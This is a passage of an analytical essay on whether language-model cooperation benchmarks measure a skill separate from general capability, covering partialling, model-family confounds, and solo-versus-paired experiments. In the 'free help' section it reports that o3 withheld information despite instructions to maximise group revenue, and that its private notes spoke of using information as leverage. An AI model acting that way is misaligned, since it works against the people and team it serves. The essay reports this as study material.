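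where u is the ratio of the two spreads, here 1/3. The benchmark and its noise are the same as before. Differences in range like this make it unsafe to compare correlations between studies.

The range varies mainly with release date. In a separate analysis of benchmark correlations, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but a pair could have as few as five models in common. Epoch AI warns that training compute and release date both correlate with general capability, so scores on benchmarks that span many years tend to correlate strongly, while scores from a narrow window of releases can correlate less.

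Controlling for release date is of limited help because date is itself a rough proxy for g, with the same problems as any noisy proxy. Its relationship with cooperative disposition also differs by developer, since cooperation rates fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's. A study of 41 models has too little data to fit a separate slope for each developer.

Convenience also affects which models are tested and how many trials each gets. Qwen models are numerous in these studies partly because Alibaba publishes many sizes. The most expensive closed models tend to get the fewest trials, as in the game study of 25 models, so their scores are noisier. These are also the models whose cooperation people most want to compare.

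### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each family. This removes the duplication and needs no statistical model of how related language models resemble one another, but it leaves very little data. With 12 family averages and five controls, the 95% confidence interval for a partial correlation of 0.3 would run from about −0.59 to 0.86. Averaging also hides differences within a family, such as the gap in cooperation between Anthropic's small and large models.

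**Family random effects** keep every model in the analysis. The regression gains a term f for each family, alongside the term u for each model:

score = α + β × (cooperation) + γ × (capability) + f_family + u_model + error

The analysis assumes that the family terms come from one distribution and estimates its spread, which is hard to do from a dozen families. Kumar and colleagues used family terms in their regression on game behaviour, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation between families ran from 0.030 to 0.163, a more than fivefold range. Hardy and colleagues extended their variance model to let the baselines and the effects of model size correlate, and the fit was singular, meaning that the data could not support all of the model's terms.

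Linguists face the same difficulty because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) shows how to fit a model with separate correlations for language families and individual languages. In its example, the estimated correlation between two features at the level of individual languages was 0.50, but the interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98. After the model accounted for families, the data gave little evidence about whether the features were related.

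Random effects also assume that the family terms are unrelated to the predictors. This fails if a developer's training raises both cooperation scores and the quality of the work. Giving each family its own fixed intercept avoids the assumption, but 12 intercepts and 11 predictors would mean estimating 23 coefficients from 41 data points. Fixed intercepts would also remove all differences between families, including real ones.

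**Resampling whole families** gives intervals without assuming a particular distribution. The analyst draws families at random with replacement, keeps all the members of each family drawn, repeats the analysis, and uses the spread of results as the interval. This method is unstable when one family dominates. With nine developers, about 35% of the samples would contain no Qwen models, and about 26% would contain all 15 Qwen models at least twice.

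The method can also miss real effects. Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores in which the tasks fell into groups about as strongly as they do in people. The true grouping beat at least 95% of random groupings in 97 of the sets. But the interval for the gain in prediction, computed by resampling model families, excluded zero in only 26. Their finding that psychological groups add no reliable predictive value is therefore weaker evidence against a separate social ability than it might seem.

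**Leaving one family out** at a time takes little work and is easy to explain. It shows whether a result depends on a single developer, as the developer effect in the analysis of reasoning texts depended on Anthropic. Hou and colleagues used the same approach and found that the small gain from their task groups depended on one DeepSeek family and two of the 13 tasks. But the check also shrinks the sample. Without Alibaba's models, the study of 41 models would have 26, and the interval for a partial correlation of 0.3 would run from −0.15 to 0.65. A result that disappeared could have been a family artefact or a real effect that was undetectable in the smaller sample. Leaving out a family also doesn't address similarities between models from different companies.

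Suppose two developers have each released 20 models, and one developer's models score much higher on both cooperation and capability. Even if the two scores are unrelated within each developer, a plot of all 40 models would show a strong correlation, which comes from a single difference between the two companies. Related species pose the same problem in evolutionary biology, and Felsenstein's *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985) set out the method of independent contrasts to address it.

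Felsenstein's method replaces the species with differences between neighbours on the family tree. For two models that share a parent, the contrast is

(x₁ − x₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are their scores and v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the branches that lead to them. The calculation then moves up the tree, comparing estimated ancestors. The 40 models give 39 contrasts, 38 within the two developers and one between them. The 38 show no relationship, so the false correlation largely disappears.

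The method needs a family tree of the models, and developers rarely publish full lineages. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers a tree from model-generated text, treating the tokens that follow a given prompt like the variants of a gene. It recovered known families and sub-families of open models, which makes contrasts at least feasible. But the ancestry of language models is not always a tree. A merged model has several parents, and a model trained on a competitor's outputs inherits traits from that competitor's model without any official link to it.

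Contrasts also magnify noise between closely related models. If the branches between two sibling models add up to 0.04, the formula multiplies the difference in their scores, including any error, by five. The method also assumes that traits drift gradually, in proportion to branch length. But cooperative disposition can change abruptly when a company alters its training, as it seems to have done between GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. A jump like that on a short branch would produce a very large contrast that could decide the result by itself.

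## Whether partialling removes real cooperative skill

A larger and more varied set of models would reduce all of these errors. Even with thousands of unrelated models and a perfect measure of general capability (g), one could still object that partialling removes part of the skill a cooperation benchmark is meant to measure.

### Subtracting a cause of the skill

To cooperate well, a model must plan several steps ahead, work out what its partner knows and wants, and explain clearly what it will do. Much of each ability comes from general capability. If more capable models cooperate better because they plan and communicate better, the part of the cooperation score that capability predicts measures cooperative skill, and a residual score removes it.

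Suppose an analyst standardises both scores to mean 0 and variance 1 and finds a slope of 0.8.

| Model | Capability | Cooperation score | Predicted cooperation | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

Model B ranks first on the residual score, although A's cooperation score is 1.7 standard deviations higher. Anyone choosing a teammate would want A.

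Reversals like this are common. With a slope of 0.8, residual scores correlate 0.6 with raw scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the two rankings order a random pair of models differently arccos(0.6)/π, or about 30%, of the time. The figure is 17% when capability and cooperation correlate 0.5, and 36% when they correlate 0.9.

If cooperative skill means how well a model can cooperate when it is trying to, then partialling does remove real skill, because it doesn't matter where the ability came from. Defenders of partialling must mean something narrower, such as the ability to cooperate better than equally capable models. That is reasonable to study, but a ranking of it should not be called "most cooperative models".

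### A residual measures something different

Clinical psychologists have raised the related problem that nobody may know what a variable measures after partialling. Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, demonstrated this with data from 696 men in a minimum-security prison. A questionnaire completed by 332 of them had one scale for proactive aggression, such as using force to get money, and another for reactive aggression, such as hitting someone who teased them. The two scales correlated 0.80.

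Lynam and colleagues estimated how each of two scales related to 14 other measures, including neuroticism, egocentricity and fearlessness. They then removed from each scale what it shared with the other and repeated the analysis. They compared sets of 14 results using a similarity coefficient that equals 1 when two sets are identical.

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Raw proactive and raw reactive aggression | 0.98 |
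| Residual proactive and residual reactive aggression | 0.02 |
| Raw and residual proactive aggression | 0.41 |
| Raw and residual reactive aggression | 0.87 |

Raw proactive aggression was therefore more similar to raw reactive aggression than to its own residual. After partialling, its link with fearlessness vanished and its link with coldheartedness more than tripled. The exact similarities depend on the units of the 14 measures, because measures with large coefficients count most, but the units don't affect the changes in individual links.

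How much partialling changes two scores depends on more than the correlation between them. Two parts of a standard psychopathy rating correlated 0.50 in the same sample. The part covering an impulsive, antisocial lifestyle kept almost the same pattern of results after partialling (0.98), while the part covering callous and manipulative traits did not (0.20). Callous men were, if anything, slightly more fearless than others before partialling, and clearly less fearless after it.

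Something similar could easily happen to a cooperation score. Suppose cooperative skill and cooperative disposition each account for half of its variance, skill correlates 0.9 with g, and disposition is unrelated to g. Removing g leaves only 19% of the skill variance but all of the disposition variance, so disposition makes up 1/1.19, or 84%, of the residual variance. The residual then mostly measures how inclined a model is to cooperate, even though the original score measured skill and disposition equally.

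Lynam and colleagues allow partialling but advise researchers to decide whether their conclusions concern the original scale or the residual, to report raw results next to partial ones, and to describe findings about the residual as such. They also warn against picking whichever result suits a theory. They think partialling works best when the measures are reliable, each cover one narrow thing, and overlap only moderately, but cooperation benchmarks often meet none of these conditions.

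In *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores*, Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023) ran two simulations of how partialling distorts variables and concluded that it is rarely advisable. They recommend defining and measuring constructs so that partialling isn't needed. That is good advice but hard to follow for cooperative skill. Wu and colleagues designed their teamwork benchmark to exclude individual ability, and its scores still correlated 0.92 with a capability index.

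### Capability tests that contain cooperation

A capability proxy can also measure some cooperative skill. Instruction following is the most likely case, since working out what someone wants and doing it within the limits they set is a large part of cooperating. If better cooperators score higher on an instruction-following test, controlling for that score removes some of the skill that sets them apart, even if that skill is unrelated to g.

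Suppose cooperation scores load 0.7 on g and 0.5 on a cooperative skill that is unrelated to g. One proxy for g loads 0.8 on g alone. A second loads 0.8 on g and 0.4 on the cooperative skill.

| Score | Correlation with the separate cooperative skill |
|---|---|
| Raw cooperation score | 0.50 |
| Residual from the first proxy | 0.60 |
| Residual from the second proxy | 0.30 |

Partialling with a clean proxy makes the score a better measure of the separate skill, but with the contaminated proxy, the residual is a worse measure than the raw score. An analyst could not detect this from the regression output, because the contaminated proxy correlates more strongly with cooperation (0.76 rather than 0.56) and so looks like the better control.

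Leaving instruction following out of the controls is also a problem, because the residual would then include it, as the cooperation factor discussed earlier does. The analyst has to decide which parts of instruction following belong to cooperation before choosing the controls. A sensible check is to run the analysis with and without the instruction-following test as a control and report both results.

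### What residual scores are good for

Defenders of partialling can accept the example of models A and B and still use residual scores. Partialling is meant to show whether a benchmark adds information beyond capability tests, so an odd ranking by skill doesn't count against it. Lynam and colleagues agree that partialling causes little trouble when researchers only want to know how much a scale adds to a prediction.

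Partialling also loses no information as long as the analyst keeps the capability proxy. Suppose a model's success in team projects is 0.5 × cooperation + 0.2 × capability. Since cooperation is 0.8 × capability plus the residual, the same prediction is

0.5 × residual + 0.6 × capability

Both formulas give 1.3 for model A and −0.05 for model B. The coefficient on capability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 because it now includes the skill that partialling removed from the cooperation score. That skill is lost only if someone reports the residual alone.

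Partialling can also remove nuisance variance. Lynam and colleagues describe a classic case of suppression from 1941, in which Horst used a test of mechanical ability to predict how well people would fly a plane. Adding a test of verbal ability made the mechanical test a better predictor, because people had to read the mechanical test's directions and their reading skill had been obscuring the part of the score that mattered for flying. Language models also have to read the rules of a cooperation game, so some of what capability contributes to their scores is probably reading skill.

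The reply therefore seems sound, but only for a narrow claim. Even that claim needs care because, as Westfall and Yarkoni showed, a test can easily seem to add information just because the control is noisy. Anyone who reports a residual should also report the raw score and the proxy, and allow for error in the proxy.

### When capability is a confounder and when it is a pathway

Whether to remove capability depends on the question, and a causal diagram helps to show why. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Suppose capability improves team results in two ways:

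capability → cooperative skill → team results

capability → team results

Capability might raise team results through cooperative skill, for example by improving planning with a partner, and also directly, for example by improving code. Suppose that, in standardised units, capability raises cooperative skill by 0.8, cooperative skill raises team results by 0.3, and capability raises team results directly by 0.4.

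Capability is a confounder because it affects both cooperative skill and team results, so a researcher has to control for it to estimate the effect of skill on results. Without this control, the regression gives an effect of 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.62, more than twice the real effect of 0.3 that it gives when capability is included.

Now suppose a developer wants to know whether more pretraining, which raises capability by one unit, improves team results. The full effect is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64. Controlling for capability would reduce the estimated effect to zero, because pretraining improves team results only by raising capability. The developer would wrongly conclude that pretraining does nothing for teamwork.

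| Question | Role of capability | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| How well does this model cooperate? | Part of the skill | No |
| Does cooperative skill improve team results? | Confounder | Yes |
| Does more pretraining improve teamwork? | Pathway | No |
| Does the benchmark add to existing capability tests? | Competing predictor | Yes, allowing for error |

With a contaminated proxy, the causal diagram also has an arrow from cooperative skill to the instruction-following score. Controlling for something the skill causes removes part of the skill's effect, so the second row of the table holds only if the skill does not affect the proxy.

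These diagrams are assumptions that the correlations cannot confirm, because the same three correlations would arise if cooperative skill caused capability or if a training recipe caused both. A single training run also produces capability and cooperative skill together, so capability is not a separate, earlier event.

### People who raise their team's results

Experiments on people can settle part of this question because researchers can assign people to teams at random. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) tested whether some people make teams do better than expected from the members' individual abilities. In their example, adding a grandmaster would improve a chess team but would not show that the grandmaster is good at teamwork.

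Participants first worked alone on three tasks: memorising words, pictures and stories; finding the maximum of an unknown function; and solving pattern puzzles. They then came to a laboratory and did versions of the same tasks in randomly chosen teams of three. Most joined four different teams. Weidmann and Deming predicted each team's results from its members' individual scores and averaged the prediction errors over the tasks. A person's team player index is the average error of all the teams that person joined. The index is a residual score, but random assignment to several teams separates the person's contribution from their teammates'.

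The analysis covered 255 people and 343 teams. Replacing an average member with someone one standard deviation higher in this team player effect raised a team's results by 0.13 standard deviations (p = 0.026), about 65% of the effect of individual skill at the task. Without the controls for individual skill, the effect was 0.24 standard deviations. Controlling for skill cut the standard deviation of people's contributions nearly in half and their variance by about 72%. The 0.13 estimate is better evidence that a separate teamwork ability exists, but the 0.24 estimate is more relevant to an employer choosing a new team member.

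The controls also changed what the index correlated with:

| Individual measure | Correlation without skill controls | Correlation with skill controls |
|---|---|---|
| IQ test | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Reading emotions from photographs of eyes | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Weidmann and Deming explain the first row by saying that IQ helps teams almost entirely through skill at the task, the pathway in the diagram above. But the pattern-puzzle test used to measure IQ was also one of the skill controls, so the drop to near zero is partly built into the method. This problem doesn't affect the second row, where skill at reading emotions was still associated with being a good team player, although the link was about half as strong.

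The evidence for a general teamwork ability is fairly good but not conclusive. On a fourth task, in which 85 teams had to break a number code, teams with a higher average index did better by 0.145 standard deviations, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.185). Measurement error is another concern, because noisy individual scores would leave some ordinary skill in the index. Surprisingly, correcting for it raised the estimated effect to 0.16, so there is no sign that noise created the effect.

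Weidmann and Deming think team players may improve their teams partly by getting others to try harder. In the memory task, most teams gave each member different material to memorise, so teammates could not help one another remember. Even so, people remembered more when their teammates were better at reading emotions. Teams with a strong team player were also less likely to rush the pattern puzzles (5% compared with 13%).

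### Emotional intelligence as a part of general intelligence

Sceptics have long suspected that emotional intelligence is just ordinary intelligence applied to feelings, and cooperative skill raises a similar doubt. MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, tested this for emotional intelligence by fitting single-factor, correlated-factor, hierarchical and bifactor models to the scores of 688 students. In the best model, which was hierarchical, perceiving, understanding and managing emotions form an emotional intelligence factor. That factor depends on general intelligence (g), as do fluid intelligence (solving new problems) and visual processing.

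Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, repeated the analysis with different tests and 830 people. Emotional intelligence loaded 0.70 on g and fluid intelligence loaded 0.74, so g explains about half the variance in each.

A high loading on g would show that a cooperation benchmark is largely redundant for someone who already has good capability scores. It would not show that cooperative skill is unreal or that only the part g leaves unexplained counts. Similarly, g explains half of fluid intelligence, but few psychologists would say that this makes fluid intelligence unreal or that a person's fluid intelligence is whatever remains after removing g.

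The replication supports the higher-order structure less firmly than the loadings suggest. To get a solution, Evans and colleagues had to set the leftover variance of the verbal reasoning factor to zero, which makes g identical to verbal reasoning in their model. Two of the three emotion tests consist of written scenarios, so a g defined this way may also include some skill at reading them. A model with five freely correlated factors and no g fitted just as well, and none of the bifactor models reached a solution. How much of emotional intelligence is separate from g therefore depends on how the test battery defines g.

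### Admission tests after removing g

Research on the SAT and ACT, the two main American college admission tests, suggests that partialling out general ability (g) does not remove everything of value, because the residuals can still predict outcomes. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (Coyle, 2018) reviews a series of such studies that began with Coyle and Pillow's *SAT and ACT Predict College GPA After Removing g* (2008). The main data came from a national survey of 8,989 young Americans. Coyle and Pillow estimated g from 12 US military selection tests, removed it from the admission scores, and used the residuals to predict first-year college grades.

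The coefficients were about 0.30 for both g and the residuals. Since the admission tests correlated 0.78 with g, their total correlation with grades should be about

0.78 × 0.30 + 0.63 × 0.30 = 0.42

where 0.63 is √(1 − 0.78²). This is close to the 0.43 that Coyle reports. The first term, which comes from g, is slightly more than half of the total. Removing g therefore left a useful predictor but weakened it, which is roughly what the objection and the reply would each lead one to expect.

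Residuals can also show where someone's strengths lie. In a study of 160,670 students, those with high mathematics residuals earned better grades in science and engineering and worse grades in the humanities, while the reverse held for those with high verbal residuals. Coyle's explanation is that time spent on one subject takes time away from the other. But part of the trade-off comes from how residuals are calculated. If an analyst subtracts the average of a mathematics score M and a verbal score V from each, the residuals are (M − V)/2 and (V − M)/2, so one must fall whenever the other rises. Coyle's factor models are less extreme, but they can also push the residuals in opposite directions when g comes from few tests. An analyst who subtracts a benchmark average that includes cooperation scores could likewise wrongly conclude that cooperative models are worse at mathematics.

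Not every residual is useful. Coyle's *Non-g residuals of group factors predict ability tilt, college majors, and jobs* (2018) removed g from four broader abilities measured by the armed forces tests. The math and verbal residuals predicted college subjects and jobs, but the residuals for mental speed and technical skills predicted almost nothing. Coyle also reviews earlier research in which g accounted for 80% to 90% of the predictable variance in school achievement, and the rest of a test correlated less than 0.10 with job training and productivity.

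Even a residual that predicts an outcome may not measure an ability. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* argues that studies predicting college grades should also include high school grades, which overlap with both g and conscientiousness. Without them, an admission test residual might partly reflect diligence or good schooling.

### Where language models differ from people

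Social and capability scores are much more closely correlated in language models than in people. In Evans and colleagues' data on people, emotion tests correlated 0.38 on average with reasoning tests, and the five abilities correlated only 0.63 on average even after the factor model removed measurement error. Paech's emotion benchmark for models correlated 0.97 with MMLU. Much of this difference probably arises because the models varied widely in capability, while the people were all adults who could complete an hour of questionnaires. Partialling can therefore leave half the variance in emotional intelligence scores in people and almost none in a similar benchmark in models, but this doesn't show that models lack a separate ability.

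Language model tests also share a format. People in these studies looked at photographs, solved visual puzzles and talked face to face, while models mostly read a prompt and write an answer. Reading and formatting skills therefore affect nearly every model score and become part of the g that partialling removes. Removing them does not remove cooperative skill, so the objection is somewhat weaker for models in this respect.

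Teams of people also differ from the teams in most model studies. Weidmann and Deming could identify a person's contribution because that person worked with several sets of randomly chosen strangers. Kumar and colleagues built each team from copies of one model, so a strong result could come from a model that helps its partners or from partners that need little help. Good team players also seem to make other people try harder, and it is unclear whether anything similar happens with language models.

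Coyle's explanation for trade-offs may not apply to language models either. It is based on students' limited time, but a developer can add training in both mathematics and negotiation if the budget allows. Any trade-off would depend on the developer's priorities, and all the models in a family would probably share it.

A language model can join thousands of teams, whereas Weidmann and Deming's participants each joined at most four. Researchers could therefore measure each model's contribution to its teams very precisely, but they would still need many models to explain why some contribute more than others.

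## Experiments that hold the model fixed

Residuals and factor models compare many language models, so they depend on a good measure of general capability (g) and a large, varied sample. Another approach can work with a single model. Researchers give it two versions of a task that match as closely as possible, except that one requires a partner. Both scores come from the same model, so g is the same for each.

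### The solo-to-joint difference

The basic measure is

difference = (score alone with all the information) − (score of a pair that shares the information)

These experiments compare a model's solo score with the score of a pair, usually two copies of that model. The solo score is the control, so researchers don't have to choose a capability proxy. Differences between developers also cannot create the result, whereas they can create a correlation across models.

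The difference between solo and paired scores reflects more than cooperative skill. A pair has to write and read messages, follow a longer conversation and combine facts that a solo model sees in one place. A model could lose points on any of these without being bad at understanding or helping a partner.

The amount of work per agent can also differ between the solo and joint versions of a task. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 programming tasks, each with two new features to add to the same software. One agent adds both features in the solo version, while in the joint version two agents add one each in separate copies of the code, and a program merges their changes. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the solo rate, even though each agent had only half as much to build. Two Qwen models showed smaller differences, but they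 also did badly alone, so their success rates had less room to fall.

Choosing tasks that most models can do alone avoids this floor but creates a ceiling. If every model scores nearly 100% alone, the difference is about 100% minus the joint score, so it ranks models almost exactly as the joint score does. Stronger models may find the joint version easier, so g can affect the ranking again, as it did in the teamwork scores of Wu and colleagues. Holding the model fixed can show that a model scores lower when it needs a partner, but it does not remove g from comparisons of how much the score drops across models.

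Those comparisons are also noisier. Suppose a model succeeds in 90 of 100 runs alone and 50 of 100 runs in a pair. The 40-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The margin for comparing two such differences is about 16 points, so detecting a model's loss is much easier than ranking models by their losses.

The joint score should measure results rather than how often a model turns to its partner. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four models solved mazes alone and then with people. The models that were reliable alone almost always acted on their own when the person had no advantage, but involved the person in roughly 80% of initial decisions when the person's route was shorter. Relying on a partner less often can therefore be the right division of labour.

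### Mazes with half the map hidden

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on small text mazes in three versions:

- one model sees the whole map
- one model sees two partial maps, which together show everything
- two copies of the model see one partial map each and have to talk

The middle version separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with a partner. Each model had 100 runs per version. Scoring gives partial credit, so agents that stop two steps from the goal on an eight-step route score (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

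Half of the models scored almost perfectly with the whole map. About a third did clearly worse with two partial maps, and nearly all did worse in pairs than alone. In one failed run, the first Grok 3 agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The agents did not notice the mismatch at first because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which read the same in either order. OpenAI's o3 avoided such problems by starting with a full coordinate system and asking for the missing cells.

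Davidson and colleagues take their results as proof that collaboration can be a "distinct axis of capability". The evidence supports part of this claim. GPT-4.1 mini can solve these mazes alone, but when paired with itself it found a correct route in only 1% of runs, which its solo score would not predict.

But the pair scores also largely follow capability. GPT-5 pairs scored 0.99, GPT-5 mini pairs 0.86 and GPT-5 nano pairs 0.38. The clearest exception is Grok 3, whose pairs scored 0.41, compared with 0.90 for the smaller Grok 3 mini. Grok 3 mini reasons at length before it answers and Grok 3 does not, so the gap may reflect reasoning more than cooperation.

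The joint version also requires more than cooperation. A solo model writes out its whole route and can revise it, while a pair has to agree on every step. A pair that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete an eight-step route without error only about 66% of the time.

A model's score when paired with a copy of itself is not a fixed property of the model either. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48, partly because they sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program could not handle. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.86 together when Gemini opened the conversation, compared with 0.76 for a pair of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents.

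### Free help that some models do not give

The experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* removes any reason not to cooperate. Each of ten agents works on two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. The agents' instructions are to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate. The best policy is to ask for what is missing, send whatever others request, and submit each finished task. A simple program that does this completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

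Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that optimum, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 17%. The correlation with Arena ratings was 0.16, but it is based on eight models and is weaker evidence than the experiments in which a program took over part of the exchange. In one version, the program made all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit tasks. In the other, it answered every request, so the agents only had to make requests and submit tasks.

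| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

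(Percentages of the optimum.)

o3 did almost perfectly when it didn't have to send anything, so it is able to ask and submit. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, sharing readily but asking and submitting poorly. Across the eight models, the two automated columns correlate −0.17, so there is no sign that models good at one side of the exchange are good at the other.

In the study, a low score with automated requests is taken as unwillingness to help. This interpretation fits o3 fairly well, since about 39% of its private notes contained phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

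Withholding explains o3-mini's result much less well. The model's score fell from 50% to 17% when a program took over some of its work, yet only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases. The automatic requests arrive every round and may have overwhelmed it. It submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it held all the pieces, down from 95% without automation, which is a failure to finish its own tasks rather than withholding. o3 also submitted fewer than half of its finished tasks in this version, so even its score does not reflect unwillingness alone.

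### Ordinary progress and coordination in the same game

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) presents ALEM, a benchmark that gives each model two scores from the same game. Three copies of a model explore a survival world where they gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The base score is the share of the available reward for ordinary achievements that the team earns. The coordination score is the same share for achievements that involve teamwork, such as two agents mining a block at the same moment or one agent finishing a job that another started.

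On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8% for base progress and 17.5% for coordination. GPT-5.4 scored 11.8% for base progress but only 4.2% for coordination, lower than several much smaller models. On the two easier settings, its coordination score was also far below its base score, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

Across all 13 models, however, the two scores correlate at 0.71 on the hardest setting, with a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.91. Removing GPT-5.4 raises the correlation to 0.94, and removing Gemini 3.1 Pro lowers it to 0.45. The evidence that coordination is separate from base progress therefore comes mostly from GPT-5.4.

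The base score depends partly on teammates, who can help or hinder ordinary progress. Tessera and colleagues compared solo and team play for one model, Gemma 4 31B. Its base score was 12.8% alone, 11.4% with two teammates, 10.1% when each agent also had a speciality, and 7.3% in the full game. The total fall of 43% reflects both poor coordination and the time agents spent on joint tasks, which the base score does not count.

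### Changing cooperation within one model

Researchers can also change something that should affect cooperation and check whether the model's other abilities stay the same. ALEM is useful for this because it reports scores for both after each change.

| Change on the hardest setting | Model | Coordination score | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove messages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5% → 5.3% | 13.8% → 11.6% |
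| Remove messages | Gemma 4 31B | 8.8% → 3.8% | 7.3% → 8.3% |
| Remove private notes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5% → 13.1% | 13.8% → 13.6% |
| Remove private notes | Gemma 4 31B | 8.8% → 8.6% | 7.3% → 8.6% |
| Reduce reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5% → 9.7% | 13.8% → 10.3% |
| Turn off reasoning | Gemma 4 31B | 8.8% → 5.5% | 7.3% → 4.6% |
| Explain joint actions and mark joint targets | Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% → 8.8% | 10.1% → 7.3% |

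Removing messages cut Gemini's coordination score by 70% and its base score by 16%. Reducing reasoning lowered both scores, as one would expect if both depend on g. But agents that cannot talk face a harder joint task, so the drop without messages shows that coordination in ALEM needs communication, not that Gemini has a separate cooperative skill. Similarly, Gemma gained 8.1 points in coordination after it learned how joint actions work but lost 2.8 points in base progress, perhaps because it spent more time on joint targets.

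In the programming tasks of Khatua and colleagues, letting agents message each other significantly reduced conflicts between their changes for most models but did not significantly raise success. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports the strongest effect on disposition. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information shared raised o3's output from 34 to 100 tasks, or from 17% to 49% of the optimum. The same bonus changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's output by 1%. The study did not rerun any capability benchmark, but more capability cannot explain o3's gain, because the bonus applied only inside the game and did not change the model's weights.

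Unwillingness may not fully explain o3's low score, though. Spelling out the steps (ask, send, submit), without any payment, raised its output by 83%, which suggests that o3 had partly misunderstood what the instruction to cooperate required.

Prompts can also reduce failures of cooperative skill. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents puzzles that each model could usually solve alone. Pairs that failed stated facts neither agent had seen, did not ask for missing information, did not combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. Adding one instruction against each mistake raised the pairs' scores by 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1 and closed about 38% (±14 percentage points) of the gap to solo performance.

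This does not show that the prompt improved a separate ability. An instruction to recompute an answer before accepting it might also improve a model's solo work, and the 38% uses the original solo score as its ceiling. The model's ordinary exam scores stay the same because its weights do, but they would also stay the same if the prompt improved only algebra.

Fine-tuning would allow a stronger test, because the change persists across tasks. Researchers could train a model on some cooperation tasks, then rerun its capability benchmarks and test it on cooperation tasks it was not trained on. If its scores on the untrained cooperation tasks rose while its capability scores stayed flat, that would be good evidence of a cooperative skill that can change separately from g. If its cooperation scores rose only on the training tasks, the model would have learned something narrower.

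### Whether the differences agree across tasks

A model that solves mazes alone but fails at them with a partner may not have a general weakness in cooperation. If one cooperative ability spans many tasks, models whose scores drop little when they work with a partner on one task should also show small drops on other tasks, even after controlling for general capability.

Sun and colleagues come closest to testing this. They gave 11 models 32 tasks from three families. Partners must agree on directions and coordinates in spatial tasks, such as finding a path, on names and categories in relational tasks, and on how to number and order things in constraint puzzles. Each model did each task 50 times alone and 50 times paired with a copy of itself.

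Every model lost the largest share of its solo score on spatial tasks, a smaller share on relational tasks and the smallest on constraint puzzles. This ordering shows that the tasks differ consistently in difficulty. Evidence of a cooperative ability would require consistent differences between models, which the ordering does not measure.

There is also some evidence of consistent differences between models. A regression whose inputs included model identity, task family and features of the conversation predicted the losses on unseen tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual values. The weakest models had the largest positive coefficients, so general capability may account for much of what carries over from task to task.

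Sun and colleagues also report that the loss shrinks steadily as capability rises, starting at roughly half the solo score for the weakest models. Their chart orders the models by average loss, which guarantees a steady trend in the averages, so the claim needs a separate ranking of capability to support it. The general pattern is plausible, given that pairs of GPT-5 scored 0.93 across the tasks and pairs of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35.

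To find a separate cooperative ability in these data, one would correlate the models' losses in two task families while controlling for capability. With 11 models and one control, that partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to reach conventional significance.

Comparing results across studies also gives a rough check. Seven models appear in both the maze experiment of Davidson and colleagues and the free-help experiment, and six of them have exact pair scores on mazes. Those scores correlate only 0.19 with the six models' unassisted scores in the free-help game. o3 scored 0.88 on mazes but reached 17% of the optimum when sharing was free, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 and reached 65%.

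The maze scores correlate 0.60 with the scores when a program did the sending and −0.12 with the scores when a program made the requests. One would expect this if mazes mostly test skill and the free-help game also tests disposition. But six models are far too few to be confident in any of the three correlations or the differences between them.

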